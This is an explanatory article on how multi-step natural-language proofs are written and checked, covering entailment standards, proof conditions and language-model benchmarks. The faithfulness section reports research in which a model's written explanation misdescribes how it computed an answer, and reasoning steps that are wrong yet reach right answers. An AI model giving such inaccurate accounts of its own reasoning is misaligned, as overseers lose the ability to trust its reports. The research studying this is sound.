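# Multi-step proofs in natural language: how they are written and what makes each step checkable

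## What a natural-language proof is

A natural-language proof is a series of ordinary sentences that leads from statements taken as given to a conclusion. Each new sentence is supposed to follow from earlier ones, so a reader can check the argument step by step instead of accepting or rejecting it whole. People have long argued this way in courts and geometry lessons. Since about 2020, researchers have also trained language models, the text-generating programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, to write such proofs, because an answer alone gives a user no reasoning to check.

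### An example: why Charlie is quiet

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, present a model that answers questions about small invented worlds and writes a proof for each answer. One of those worlds contains these sentences, slightly shortened:

- F1: Charlie is blue.
- F2: Charlie is big.
- R1: Blue people are kind.
- R2: Kind people are young.
- R3: Big young people are quiet.

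The question is whether Charlie is quiet. All five sentences are premises, meaning that the proof takes them as given. F1 and F2 are facts about one individual, while R1, R2 and R3 are rules about everybody. "Charlie is quiet" is the hypothesis, the sentence that the proof has to establish. Getting there takes three steps, a step being one inference from one or more premises to one conclusion:

1. F1 and R1 give "Charlie is kind".
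2. "Charlie is kind" and R2 give "Charlie is young".
3. "Charlie is young", F2 and R3 give "Charlie is quiet".

"Charlie is kind" and "Charlie is young" are intermediate conclusions: one step derives them and a later step uses them. (The inputs of a single step also go by the name of premises, so "Charlie is kind" is the conclusion of step 1 and a premise of step 2.) The steps taken together form a chain, whatever its shape. This one is a tree:

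```
Charlie is quiet                    hypothesis (step 3)
├── Charlie is big                  F2
├── Big young people are quiet      R3
└── Charlie is young                intermediate conclusion (step 2)
    ├── Kind people are young       R2
    └── Charlie is kind             intermediate conclusion (step 1)
        ├── Charlie is blue         F1
        └── Blue people are kind    R1
```

A natural-language proof can be drawn as a tree, with the hypothesis at the root and the premises as the leaves. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) use this layout in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* to explain answers to school science questions. They call a tree valid if each sentence above the leaves follows from the sentences directly beneath it. Tafjord and colleagues draw proofs as graphs, placing each rule between the facts that satisfy it and the fact it yields. A graph also allows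 two later steps to share one intermediate conclusion.

Charlie's world also includes the facts that Erin is young and Dave is white, and a rule, R4, that anyone who is young and not kind is big. These sentences are distractors that the proof about Charlie doesn't need, and part of writing a proof is leaving them out.

A writer can search for the chain in two directions. Forward chaining starts from the premises and derives whatever follows until it reaches the hypothesis: Charlie is blue, so he is kind, so he is young, and so on. Tafjord and colleagues build one version of their system on exhaustive forward chaining and concede that it is wasteful, since it derives everything it can before looking for the hypothesis. In their set of puzzles with the longest proofs, about ten conclusions follow from an average theory. Backward chaining starts from the hypothesis and looks for what would establish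 it. By R3, Charlie is quiet if he is big and young. He is big by F2. By R2 he is young if he is kind, by R1 he is kind if he is blue, and he is blue by F1. Backward chaining can also lead to dead ends. Someone who overlooked F2 might try to show that Charlie is big through R4, which would require him not to be kind. The finished proof is the same in either direction, and a reviewer does not need to know how the writer found it.

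A reviewer needs to know how to treat a statement that the premises neither prove nor disprove. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement that can't be proved from the premises counts as false. The premises don't prove that Erin is kind, so she counts as not kind, which makes her big by R4 and therefore quiet by R3. Under the open-world assumption, a statement with neither a proof nor a disproof is unknown. Whether Erin is kind is then unknown, so R4 does not apply to her, and whether she is quiet is unknown too.

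*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced the RuleTaker puzzles, which assume a closed world. Tafjord and colleagues built ProofWriter on these puzzles and made both closed-world and open-world versions. The choice affects how much a reviewer has to read. F1 and R1 are enough to check that Charlie is kind, but checking the closed-world claim that Erin is not kind means going through the entire theory and finding no way to prove that she is.

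### Two senses of "follows from"

Everything above relies on one sentence following from others, which logicians and linguists call entailment. The word has a strict sense and an everyday one.

In the strict sense, a conclusion follows from premises only if it cannot be false when they are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* calls an argument that meets this standard valid. An argument whose premises only make its conclusion highly probable does not meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives this example: all swans observed so far have been white, Smoothy is a swan, so Smoothy is white. The premises make the conclusion reasonable, but the argument is invalid because Smoothy may be a black swan.

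Even strict reviewers can disagree about how far a proof step may rely on the meanings of words. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) distinguish two cases. "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" by its form alone, so the entailment holds for any two adjectives. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what "thin" and "overweight" mean. A reviewer who accepts only formal entailment will ask for an extra premise in the second case, that no thin person is overweight, while a reviewer who holds the meanings fixed will accept the step without it.

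The everyday sense comes from recognizing textual entailment, a task on which research groups have compared their programs since 2005. Given a short text and a hypothesis, a program has to decide whether the text entails the hypothesis, and human annotators supply the right answers. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) reprints the annotators' instructions. In the second round, they were to answer yes if a person who read the text would normally conclude that the hypothesis was very probably true. They could draw on common knowledge, for instance that companies have chief executives. One text placed the office of a man named Shapiro in Century City. The organizers judged that the text entailed that he worked there, because although he could in theory work somewhere else, they thought this very unlikely.

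Dalvi and colleagues adopted this standard for their science explanations, counting a step as good if its conclusion is something "a person would typically infer". *PROVER* (Ghosal, Aditya and Choudhury, 2023) quotes a step from their collection that infers "Eruptions block sunlight" from "Eruptions produce ash clouds" and "Ash blocks sunlight". Hardly anyone would object to this step in conversation, but a strict reviewer could, because neither premise rules out an eruption whose ash falls straight to the ground.

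So the same step can be an error under one standard and acceptable under the other, and a verdict on a proof means little until the standard is known. The strict reviewer's complaint about Shapiro is that a premise is missing, something like "people work where their offices are". Once the writer adds it, the step becomes valid and the dispute usefully moves to whether the new premise is true. But ordinary explanations leave out dozens of such premises, and a proof that spelled out all of them would be so long as to be unreadable.

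Arkoudas and Batzoglou call the annotators' standard "entailment by democracy". They find it reasonable for studying how people use language but unsuitable for deciding whether an inference is correct, because people make systematic mistakes and a model trained on their judgments can learn those mistakes. The standard also becomes less reliable as a proof gets longer. If every step is strictly valid, the hypothesis follows from the original premises, but if each step is only very probable, the chance of an error grows with each one. When each step holds in 95 cases out of 100, independently of the others, all ten steps of a ten-step proof hold in only about 60. The everyday standard was made for judging a single pair of sentences, and it is much safer for that than for a long chain.

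### Four questions about a proof

Someone who asks whether a proof is any good may have one of four things in mind:

- Are the premises true?
- Is each step valid?
- Is the answer right?
- Is the proof faithful, that is, does it reflect the inferences by which the model reached its answer?

An argument can be valid even when its premises are false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were. Philosophers call an argument sound when it is valid and its premises are also true. Charlie's proof is also valid without true premises, since nobody believes that blue people are kind. Its invented rules usefully prevent a model from falling back on what it knows about the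 world.

The encyclopedia also gives the opposite case, an argument that is invalid even though its conclusion is true. All popes reside at the Vatican, and John Paul II resides at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. All three statements were true when he was alive, but the argument is invalid because the premises would also hold for a gardener who lived at the Vatican and was not a pope.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in a chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before an answer. For example, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. It miscalculates the third side as 16, but a few lines later it adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides and gives the correct answer, 30. Someone who checks only the final answer will give full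 marks, even though the written steps lead to 33. Similarly, a proof that goes directly from "Charlie is big" to "Charlie is young" reaches the right answer even though no premise supports that step.

Right answers with faulty reasoning are common enough to matter. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label every step in 437 pieces of reasoning that ten models wrote about supplied texts. Of the pieces with at least one step that the text did not support, 49.5% still reached the right answer. This figure does not estimate how often that happens in general, because the test set consists of cases on which three automatic judges had disagreed. Lucky guesses among listed options do not seem to explain it, since the share was 47.3% for multiple-choice exam questions and 51.6% for questions that required linking facts across Wikipedia passages. A gap between correct answers and correct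 proofs was visible on the RuleTaker puzzles by 2020. According to Tafjord and colleagues, an early system called PRover gave the right answer to 99.3% of the questions that needed five steps of depth, but a fully correct proof for only 65.1%. The only possible answers were "true" and "false", so an answer gave very little information about the reasoning.

Faithfulness describes the relation between the text and the model that wrote it. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors behind the output and correctly describes how they worked together, even if it doesn't report every internal computation. Experimenters can test whether a written step mattered by replacing it with its negation. If the model's answer stays the same, the model probably did not rely on that step.

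Every step of a proof can be valid even if the proof doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers found that it combines ordinary addition with something closer to a lookup table, which handles sums of "something near 36" and "something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method is correct, but the explanation leaves out a good part of what the model did. Conversely, a model gives a faithful account of a bad inference if it wrongly treats all big people as young and writes this down as its reason for calling Charlie young.

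How much faithfulness matters depends on what the proof is for. A valid proof from true premises establishes its hypothesis however the writer found it, so a reader who only wants to know whether Charlie is quiet can ignore faithfulness. It is central for a reader deciding whether to trust the model on the next puzzle. Tafjord and colleagues claim faithfulness for proofs that their system assembles from single inferences it has made. The claim is fair for the sequence of steps, but it leaves open what happens inside the model during each step.

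Terms in this literature can mislead readers because papers use them in different senses. Pham and colleagues also call a step "faithful" when the supplied text supports it. They call this context faithfulness to distinguish it from process faithfulness, which is the step's relation to the model's own reasoning. Context faithfulness concerns whether the step is correct. Barez and colleagues call reasoning "sound" when it follows proper standards such as logic, whereas philosophers would also require true premises.

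### Formal proofs and chains of sentences

In a formal proof, the validity of a step is something a program can settle. The writer uses an artificial language and a proof system, which is a fixed list of permitted small steps. The first step of Charlie's proof might look like this:

```
1. Blue(charlie)                       premise
2. for all x: Blue(x) → Kind(x)        premise
3. Blue(charlie) → Kind(charlie)       from 2, putting charlie for x
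4. Kind(charlie)                       from 1 and 3
```

The arrow means "if … then". One step in English has become two because the system allows only one small move at a time. To check line 4, a program tests whether lines 1 and 3 have the shapes "A" and "A → B", and whether line 4 is the matching "B". The check doesn't depend on what "blue" or "kind" means. Arkoudas and Batzoglou built their benchmark on proofs of this sort so that a program could locate the first real error in a model's attempt and give the same result every time.

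A program can't reliably tell what follows from an English sentence by matching its grammar. "Tony is a ferocious tiger" implies that Tony is a tiger, but "Clinton is a lame duck", which has the same grammar, does not imply that Clinton is a duck. Logicians invented artificial languages to avoid this problem by making grammar and logical form coincide. The Charlie puzzles are in English, but their facts and rules were generated in logic and then translated with templates. Each sentence therefore corresponds to a formula, and a program can work out which conclusions follow.

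A sentence about volcanoes has no such formula behind it, and there is no list of permitted steps. Dalvi and colleagues sorted 100 steps from their science explanations into six common kinds, including substituting one thing for another, applying a stated rule and merging two facts. These kinds describe how people explain things, but they don't show that a step is valid the way a proof system's rules do, because a bad substitution looks just like a good one until somebody considers what the words mean. Ghosal and colleagues accept that proofs in ordinary language lack the guarantees of a formal system, so they impose conditions of correctness, minimality, atomicity and order on the chain itself.

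## Setting the requirements for a checkable chain

Ghosal and colleagues wrote their conditions for natural language inference, a form of textual entailment in which the premise may also contradict the hypothesis or leave it undecided. Their worked examples start from image captions, with no rules supplied to connect a caption to a hypothesis. The writer has to add general facts, such as "a frisbee is a plastic toy", and the reviewer has to decide whether the result is coherent.

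### Five conditions

Call the premise P and the hypothesis H. A proof is a sequence of lines Y1, …, Ym, and each line is either a sentence that the writer infers or a fact from outside. To show that the premise contradicts the hypothesis, the writer proves "not H" instead. (Where the premise settles nothing either way, Ghosal and colleagues found such conditions hard to define.) They state their conditions in words. In symbols, with "A ⊨ B" for "B follows from A", they come to roughly this:

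- Correctness 1: each Yj is a general rule or fact, or P ⊨ Yj. Every line is either general knowledge or something that follows from the premise. A reviewer can check the lines one at a time, and knows which to look up and which to reason about.
- Correctness 2: P, Y1, …, Ym ⊨ H. The hypothesis follows from the premise and the lines together. Someone who has accepted the lines has only one more inference to check.
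- Minimality 1: no proper part of Y1, …, Yj−1 is enough to prove Yj from P, and the same goes for H. Nobody has to check a line that could not affect the result.
- Minimality 2: no inferred line splits trivially into simpler sentences, and consecutive inferred lines differ enough from each other. The ban on splittable lines is the atomicity requirement, and it lets a reviewer give each line a single verdict. The ban on near-repetition saves checking the same claim twice.
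- Order: each Yj depends only on P and Y1, …, Yj−1. A reviewer can read once from top to bottom, and no line can support itself in a circle.

"Follows" has its everyday sense here, and Ghosal and colleagues assume common knowledge, so a reviewer may fill small gaps without asking the writer to.

### The frisbee chain

Their main example goes from a dog in the snow to an animal in cold weather. Written out line by line, it looks like this:

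```
P    A dog jumping for a frisbee in the snow.                   premise
F1   A frisbee is a plastic toy.                                outside fact
I1   A dog is jumping for a plastic toy in the snow.            from P, F1
F2   Snow comes down in cold weather.                           outside fact
I2   A dog is jumping for a plastic toy in cold weather.        from I1, F2
F3   Dog is an animal.                                          outside fact
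I3   An animal is jumping for a plastic toy in cold weather.    from I2, F3
H    An animal playing with a plastic toy in cold weather.      from I3
```

Changing or adding one line is enough to break any of the conditions:

| Condition | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness 1 | I3 becomes "An animal is catching a plastic toy in cold weather." | A dog that jumps for a frisbee may miss it. |
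| Correctness 2 | H becomes "A puppy is playing with a plastic toy in cold weather." | Every line before H holds, but the dog may be old. |
| Minimality 1 | A new line, "Dogs have four legs." | The line is true and no step uses it. |
| Minimality 2 (atomicity) | I3 becomes "An animal is jumping for a plastic toy, and the weather is cold." | A reviewer who doubts only the weather can't simply reject the line. |
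| Minimality 2 (difference) | I3 becomes "In cold weather, a dog is jumping for a plastic toy." | The line repeats I2, and the last step has to turn the dog into an animal. |
| Order | I1 cites I2 instead of P and F1. | I1 rests on I2, and I2 rests on I1. |

The edit that has the animal catching the toy makes the last step look better, because catching a toy is closer to playing with it than jumping for it is. A reviewer who looks only at the end of the chain would approve. Ghosal and colleagues found the same fault in their system's output. One caption describes a person in a green robe on a couch, and the hypothesis is about a person in a robe. In between, the system changed the person to a woman and then to a girl. The hypothesis follows from the sentence about the girl, but the caption doesn't support that sentence.

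The circular edit satisfies both correctness conditions, because all its sentences and the hypothesis still follow from the premise. Only the order condition rules it out, and only if the writer has noted what each line comes from. Neither correctness condition requires these notes, but a reviewer can hardly check the proof without them.

The published chain also lacks a premise connecting jumping for a toy with playing with it, something like "a dog that jumps for a toy is playing with it". This is usually true, though a dog at a training session might be working for a biscuit. The weather step is loose too, since F2 is about falling snow and the dog may be standing in snow that fell last week. And some frisbees are made of cloth. Most people would accept all of this under the everyday standard. But a reader who objects to the frisbee or the weather can point to F1 or F2, but the chain has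 no line for the premise about playing.

### Four marked proofs

Ghosal and colleagues illustrate the first four conditions with proofs they marked themselves. The sentences below are slightly shortened. C1 and C2 are the correctness conditions, and M1 and M2 are the minimality conditions.

| Premise | Lines in between | Hypothesis | C1 | C2 | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind propels a sailing ship on a group of cruisers | Cruisers are in the water; boats are in the water | There are many boats out | yes | yes | yes | yes |
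| A girl in a red shirt and cap stands in front of playing children | A girl in a red shirt and cap is in front of others; she wears a cap and red shirt | The girl wears a red shirt | yes | yes | no | no |
| Customers browse in a market | A group of people are shopping; a bunch of people are shopping | People are shopping | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A gentleman plays a flugelhorn with his eyes closed | The gentleman is listening to music | A man plays an instrument with his eyes closed | yes | no | no | yes |

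The proof about the boats meets every requirement, although a strict reviewer could question whether "a group of boats" means "many boats". The proof about the girl is longer than necessary, since the caption already mentions her red shirt, and the line about her cap and shirt contains two claims.

The marks for the proof about shoppers don't quite fit the definition. Minimality 2 requires consecutive lines to differ, but "A group of people are shopping" and "a bunch of people are shopping" mean the same thing. The proof still passes Minimality 2 and loses its mark under Minimality 1 instead.

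The flugelhorn proof passes Correctness 1, so "the gentleman is listening to music" counts as following from the premise, which is debatable. A player normally hears what he plays, but "listening to music" suggests that somebody else is making it, and he could be practising scales. The proof fails Correctness 2, but it should pass by the definition, which requires the hypothesis to follow from the premise and the intermediate lines together. The premise alone establishes the hypothesis, given that a flugelhorn is an instrument, and adding a sentence about listening can't undo that. Whoever marked the proof was evidently asking whether the hypothesis follows from the line just before it, which it doesn't, because a man who listens to music need not be playing anything.

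That is the better question, and Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026) build it into their definition in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*. They test language models on proofs over ontologies, machine-readable collections of statements about how concepts relate, such as "every graduate is a student". A step passes if its conclusion follows from the premises it uses and each premise is either given or the conclusion of a step that has already passed. A whole proof passes if every step does and the proof reaches its target. This test covers both correctness and order. The flugelhorn proof fails if its last step cites the line about listening. If that step cites the premise instead, the proof passes and the line about listening is surplus.

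### What the human ratings measured

Ghosal and colleagues had four graduate students in computer science (five, according to an appendix) score machine-written proofs for pairs from SNLI, a large collection of image captions with hypotheses written by crowd workers. The students scored proofs from two versions of the group's system, one that retrieves outside facts and one that uses only the caption. They also scored proofs from Entailer, an earlier system by Tafjord and colleagues that works backwards from the hypothesis. The version without outside facts supplied two proofs for each of 500 randomly chosen pairs.

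| System | Correctness | Minimality | Useful facts | Hypothesis follows from premise and facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With retrieved facts | 84.66 | 74.66 | 45.18 | 82.54 |
| Without facts | 69.45 | 75.32 | – | – |
| Entailer | 74.23 | 72.66 | 31.81 | 77.27 |

The score of 84.66 is an average of partial scores, not the percentage of correct proofs. A proof with two intermediate sentences has three links: premise to first sentence, first to second, and second to hypothesis. It gets 3 points if all the links hold, 2 if only the last one fails, 1 if only the first one holds, and 0 if the first one fails, whatever comes later. For proofs of this length, an average of 84.66% could mean that 85% were perfect and the rest scored 0, or that only 54% were perfect and the rest failed only at the last link. By the same arithmetic, the share of perfect proofs in the version without facts could be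 anywhere from 8% to 69%.

Stopping at the first broken link makes sense because the later links no longer connect to the premise. The proof about the person in the green robe would score 0, even though its hypothesis is true.

For the minimality scores, the students judged only whether neighbouring sentences repeated each other, which is much narrower than the name suggests. After "A man is playing a guitar", the sentence "A guitar is being played by a man" lost the point, but "A man is playing a musical instrument" kept it. Compound and irrelevant sentences lost no points. All three systems scored between 73 and 75, which mainly shows that they repeated themselves about equally often.

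The useful-facts score is closer to Minimality 1. The best system did poorly on it, with more than half of the facts it retrieved contributing nothing to the proof. For example, it retrieved "A hand is part of the arm" for a caption about someone helping a swimmer back to land. Sometimes the collections it searched lacked the right fact. To show that a girl standing by a drum is near an instrument, the system had to use "A drum is a percussion instrument" because "A drum is an instrument" was missing.

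Correctness was 15 points higher with retrieved facts, but the facts may not explain the whole gain. That version also kept a fact only if a separate entailment model judged that the resulting sentence supported the hypothesis, and this filter alone could raise the score.

### How much to leave out

Applied literally, Minimality 1 would remove most of a good proof. Strict entailment carries through from one step to the next, so the hypothesis still follows if we delete every intermediate conclusion. If we can assume common knowledge, we can delete the outside facts too. The frisbee proof would then shrink to "a dog is jumping for a frisbee in the snow, so an animal is playing with a plastic toy in cold weather", with all its assumptions unstated.

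So minimality works only with a limit on the size of a step. A line is unnecessary if the proof still works without it and each remaining step is still a single inference from the premises it cites. I1 and I2 therefore stay, because without them one step would have to use three facts at once. No intermediate line is needed when a single inference already leads to the conclusion. For example, the system of Ghosal and colleagues inserted a sentence about a man with black hair performing between a caption about a black-haired man entertaining a crowd and the hypothesis "A man has black hair". They count this as an error because the hypothesis only rephrases part of the caption.

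It also makes sense to apply the condition only to the finished proof, not at every line. If it were applied at F2, F1 and I1 would both count as surplus, because neither helps establish that snow falls in cold weather. A proof with two separate branches would have the same problem.

Minimality is easier to define for premises than for steps. Yang and colleagues use the notion of a justification, which is a set of statements that entails the conclusion and has no smaller subset that does. A set passes this test if the conclusion follows from it but no longer follows when any one statement is removed. A conclusion can have several justifications of different sizes, so a proof may have no unnecessary premises even when a shorter proof exists. Yang and colleagues also ask models to remove unnecessary parts of individual statements. One of their examples defines a teacher as a person who teaches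 some courses and works at some school. A proof that all teachers are persons needs only the part that says a teacher is a person.

Their experiments show how much irrelevant premises can hurt a generator. They gave o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, statements from the medical terminology Snomed CT and asked it to prove conclusions from them. They included distractors, which resembled the conclusion in meaning but belonged to none of its justifications. Among proofs in the required format, 80% were fully correct with one distractor for each needed statement, and 56% with twenty. The share of answers in the required format also fell, from 92% to 62%, so fully correct proofs went from about 74% of all attempts to about 35%. Over the same range, the accuracy of individual steps fell only from 92% to 89%, so an average over steps would not have shown most of the decline.

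Yang and colleagues tested the opposite mistake by deleting between one and four needed statements. The same model was good at telling complete sets of premises from incomplete ones, with an F1 score of about 0.93 (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and its maximum is 1). It was worse at picking out which of the remaining statements still mattered, and its score on that task fell by up to 38% as more statements were deleted. The first result is some reassurance for a writer who worries about cutting too much, but a reader who notices a gap may not know what is missing. As I3 and H show, a reviewer can strike out a surplus line but has to guess a missing one, so when in doubt it is better to leave the premise in.

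Length by itself is a poor guide to whether a proof is minimal. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that for most models, correct proofs tended to be shorter than incorrect ones. One failed attempt by Gemini 2.5 ran to 2,045 lines. But for several strong models, including GPT-5.2 and o3, correct proofs were longer on average than all the model's proofs taken together. Difficulty probably explains some of the general pattern, since harder problems need longer proofs and more models fail to solve them. On 17 problems that a group of models all solved, average proof length ranged only from 8.4 steps for GPT-5 to 9.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

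### How finely to split a sentence

Ghosal and colleagues prefer "John is going to Paris. Mia is going to Paris." to one sentence about both people. A reviewer who knows that Mia is staying at home can then reject the second sentence and keep the first. But splitting the sentence loses the suggestion that John and Mia are travelling together, and some sentences can't be split at all. If John and Mia carried a piano upstairs, it doesn't follow that John carried a piano upstairs. Ghosal and colleagues propose to stop splitting at the semantic frame, roughly one event with the people and things involved in it, which can't be divided without losing context. They admit that this is hard to verify.

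Researchers who split sentences by machine do not agree on what an atom is. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) had a language model split 1,000 hypotheses from the SNLI test set and got 3,263 atoms, more than three per hypothesis. In *Atomic-SNLI*, Huang (2026) used a model built for splitting on nearly all of the same test set. There, 89.2% of the hypotheses came out as a single atom, and the average was 1.1. The results differ largely because Srikanth and Rudinger split more finely. For example, they count "There are two people" and "There are two people who are men" as separate atoms of "two men cut grass by hand". Split this way, even I3, which looks like a single claim, would become several atoms.

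Fine splitting does help to locate errors. The caption for the grass-cutting sentence describes a father and daughter riding a lawn mower. Checking each atom shows that the hypothesis is wrong about the two men and the cutting by hand, and that the rest is fine. Logically, splitting should not change the verdict on the whole hypothesis, because it follows if all its atoms do and is contradicted if any atom is.

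In practice, when Srikanth and Rudinger tested six language models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o generation, deriving the verdict on a whole sentence from the verdicts on its atoms lowered every model's accuracy, by 2 to 9 points. The models' verdicts on the atoms were consistent with their verdict on the whole sentence in only 74% to 88% of cases. The researchers examined 50 of GPT-4o's inconsistent cases for causes. Some atoms no longer made clear which person or thing in the caption they referred to. Others were oddly phrased, like "the thing the person is eating is a sandwich", or replaced the caption's "man" with "person".

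Splitting can also lose part of the content. The splitter produced eight atoms from "The man and woman are going to a movie in the city", including that there is a city and that the people are going to it, but it left out that the movie is in the city. Such losses were rare, with one in a sample of 50. A writer can test for them by checking whether the atoms together entail the original sentence.

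Huang reports that small models trained for this task do "substantially worse" on atoms than on whole sentences, but the measured gap is under 0.8 percentage points. A small gap is unsurprising because nine in ten hypotheses can't be split into atoms. After training on atoms, one small model's score rose from 76.5% to 86.6% on hypotheses with three atoms, but fell from 88% to 72% on the only 25 hypotheses with four.

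Huang added up the atoms' probabilities to get an overall verdict, because under the strict rule one mistaken verdict can cause a good sentence to be rejected. This is reasonable for a classifier with noisy judgments but risky for a proof, where a sentence with one false part is false however well the other parts score. A better response to a noisy verifier is to split sentences less, separating only claims that are simply joined by "and", repeating names instead of using pronouns, and keeping each event in one piece.

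### Which order to put things in

The order condition applies to the steps, and a chain that violates it is faulty by any standard. The order of the premises at the top is logically irrelevant, but it has affected language models' accuracy considerably. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave models facts and if-then rules and counted an answer as correct only if the whole proof was valid. All four models did best when the rules came in the order the proof uses them. With twelve rules, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 96.5% in that order to between 76% and 84.5% in other orders. The accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-L fell from 88% to 57.5% when the order was reversed. Adding distracting rules made the effect larger.

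The error analysis suggests why. The models tended to use the rules in the order listed, and when the next rule did not yet apply, they often made up the fact it needed. For PaLM 2-L, invented facts accounted for 8.5% of outcomes when the rules were listed in proof order and 30% when they were listed in reverse. Reviewers therefore have reason to look especially hard for unsupported lines when the premises are out of order.

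Premise order can affect a model's reasoning even when there are only two premises. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) covers inferences from generalizations that allow exceptions, like "birds fly". On one type of problem, Code Llama 13B's score rose from 0% to about 80% when the specific premise came before the general one, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that reversing the premises significantly reduced fallacies in most models, and notes that people show order effects too. So no single order suits every model and every kind of inference, although proof order is the best-supported choice for chains of if-then rules. As a remedy, *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) proposes training models on logically equivalent reorderings of the same material.

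A newer result showing a smaller effect of order doesn't contradict what Chen and colleagues found with full proofs. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) described lines of up to 1,024 people through statements like "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the two people at the ends. Reshuffling the statements changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. But the statements were in random order to begin with, so the experiment did not compare proof order with random order. A single statement about a person at one end can also give away the answer.

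A model that gets the right answer whatever order the rules are in may still be sensitive to that order. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models shuffled lists of rules for looking up one number from another. The more accurate models had internal states that differed more clearly between orderings. This is only a correlation, and for the longest chains it became inconclusive once Tao allowed for model size.

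Wording mattered more than shuffling in Jiang and Zhai's experiments. Changing "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy" throughout lowered GPT-4.1's score by a further 9 points and GPT-5's, at its minimal reasoning setting, by a further 11. Letting a model reason at length removed most of the loss. On the original wording, GPT-5.4 rose from 77% without reasoning to 99.9% at high effort, and it reached 99.4% on the altered version. These experiments tested models answering questions, not checking proofs, so applying the results to verifiers takes some guesswork. Still, a writer can easily list the premises in the order they are used and express the same relation in the same words throughout.

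## Obtaining reference proofs

Training a generator or testing a verifier requires proofs already known to be good. A program can produce these reference proofs by translating logic into English. This method can guarantee that every step is valid, but only for very plain sentences about invented worlds. People can write proofs about real subjects in ordinary language, but someone then has to check whether each step is valid.

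### Proofs generated from logic

The RuleTaker puzzles behind the Charlie example begin as small random programs in the style of Datalog, a simple language of facts and if-then rules. Clark and colleagues' generator draws between 1 and 16 facts and between 1 and 9 rules. One type of puzzle has four people and seven attributes, picked from pools of 10 names and 14 attributes. The other type adds relations such as chasing and eating. A rule can mention only one unspecified individual, so "If someone is young and round then they are kind" is allowed, but "if one person chases another, the second is afraid" is not.

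A program then applies the rules until nothing new follows, and notes the proofs of each conclusion. It always finishes, because there are only so many individuals and attributes. The questions come from the results. For a dataset with proofs up to depth d, the program picks one true statement at each depth from 0 to d and negates a conclusion of the same depth to get a false one. It adds as many questions again about statements that it could not prove, which makes up to 4(d + 1) questions per puzzle, half of them true. English comes in only at the end, when the program puts each rule into one of three templates:

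```
is(X, Young) and is(X, Round) → is(X, Kind)

If someone is young and round then they are kind.
All young, round people are kind.
Young, round people are kind.
```

Each dataset made this way has about 100,000 questions. Tafjord and colleagues store every possible proof of every provable answer, and some questions in their depth-5 set have more than 3,000 proofs. The alternatives at each step multiply, so if a proof uses five intermediate conclusions and each can be derived in five ways, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible proofs. With the full list, a marker can accept any correct proof, including one that no annotator would have thought of.

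The open-world versions are better references for checking steps because all their proofs start from sentences in the puzzle. A closed-world proof may start from "Erin is not kind" only because nothing proves that she is.

The labels are certain as long as the generator works properly, but the first generator had faults. It produced some rules like "If someone is not blue then Bob is happy", which Datalog forbids. A bug also let through a few puzzles with more than one consistent set of answers. For example, if anyone who is not red is blue and anyone who is not blue is red, Bob could be either colour under the closed-world assumption. Tafjord and colleagues regenerated the closed-world puzzles to remove these faults.

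The narrow range of language is harder to fix. For the ParaRules dataset, crowdworkers rephrased the sentences of about 2,000 puzzles. "Bob is cold" became "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold", and the facts that Alan is round, kind and blue became "Alan, who is round and also kind, tends to be rather blue". Someone who tends to be blue may not be blue today, but the label still comes from the original formula, so having people write the sentences makes the labels somewhat less certain.

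*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced a similar generator called PrOntoQA. It builds each example from an invented world described in first-order logic, the logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". The sentences are so regular that a program can translate a model's written reasoning back into a symbolic proof, so a tester can examine the model's own steps instead of only comparing them with a stored proof.

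A newer collection, ProverQA, has more varied language. In *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025) build each problem backwards from its goal. Their program picks a rule that could yield the goal and uses the theorem prover Prover9 to work out which conditions must be true. It repeats the process with those conditions as new goals until the proof tree is large enough. They argue that working forwards from random facts tends to produce premises that don't fit together, such as that Sawyer is a poet and that he is a large, fluffy cat.

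A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, writes a background story for each problem and translates the facts and rules into English that fits the story. It drafts a general and a specific version of each rule and keeps the general one only if it agrees with common sense. "Everyone is either a musician or a poet, but not both" fails that test, so the rule applies only to Sawyer. The benchmark has 1,500 problems with proofs of one to nine steps, each written in both logic and English. Prover9 checks the formulas but not the English, whose accuracy depends on Llama's translation.

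### Proofs written by people

No generator of this kind can explain why astronauts need oxygen in their backpacks, so Dalvi and colleagues paid people to write explanations. Three student annotators built entailment trees for 1,840 school science questions, a collection known as EntailmentBank. They followed five rules:

- Entailment: each conclusion reasonably follows from the sentences directly beneath it.
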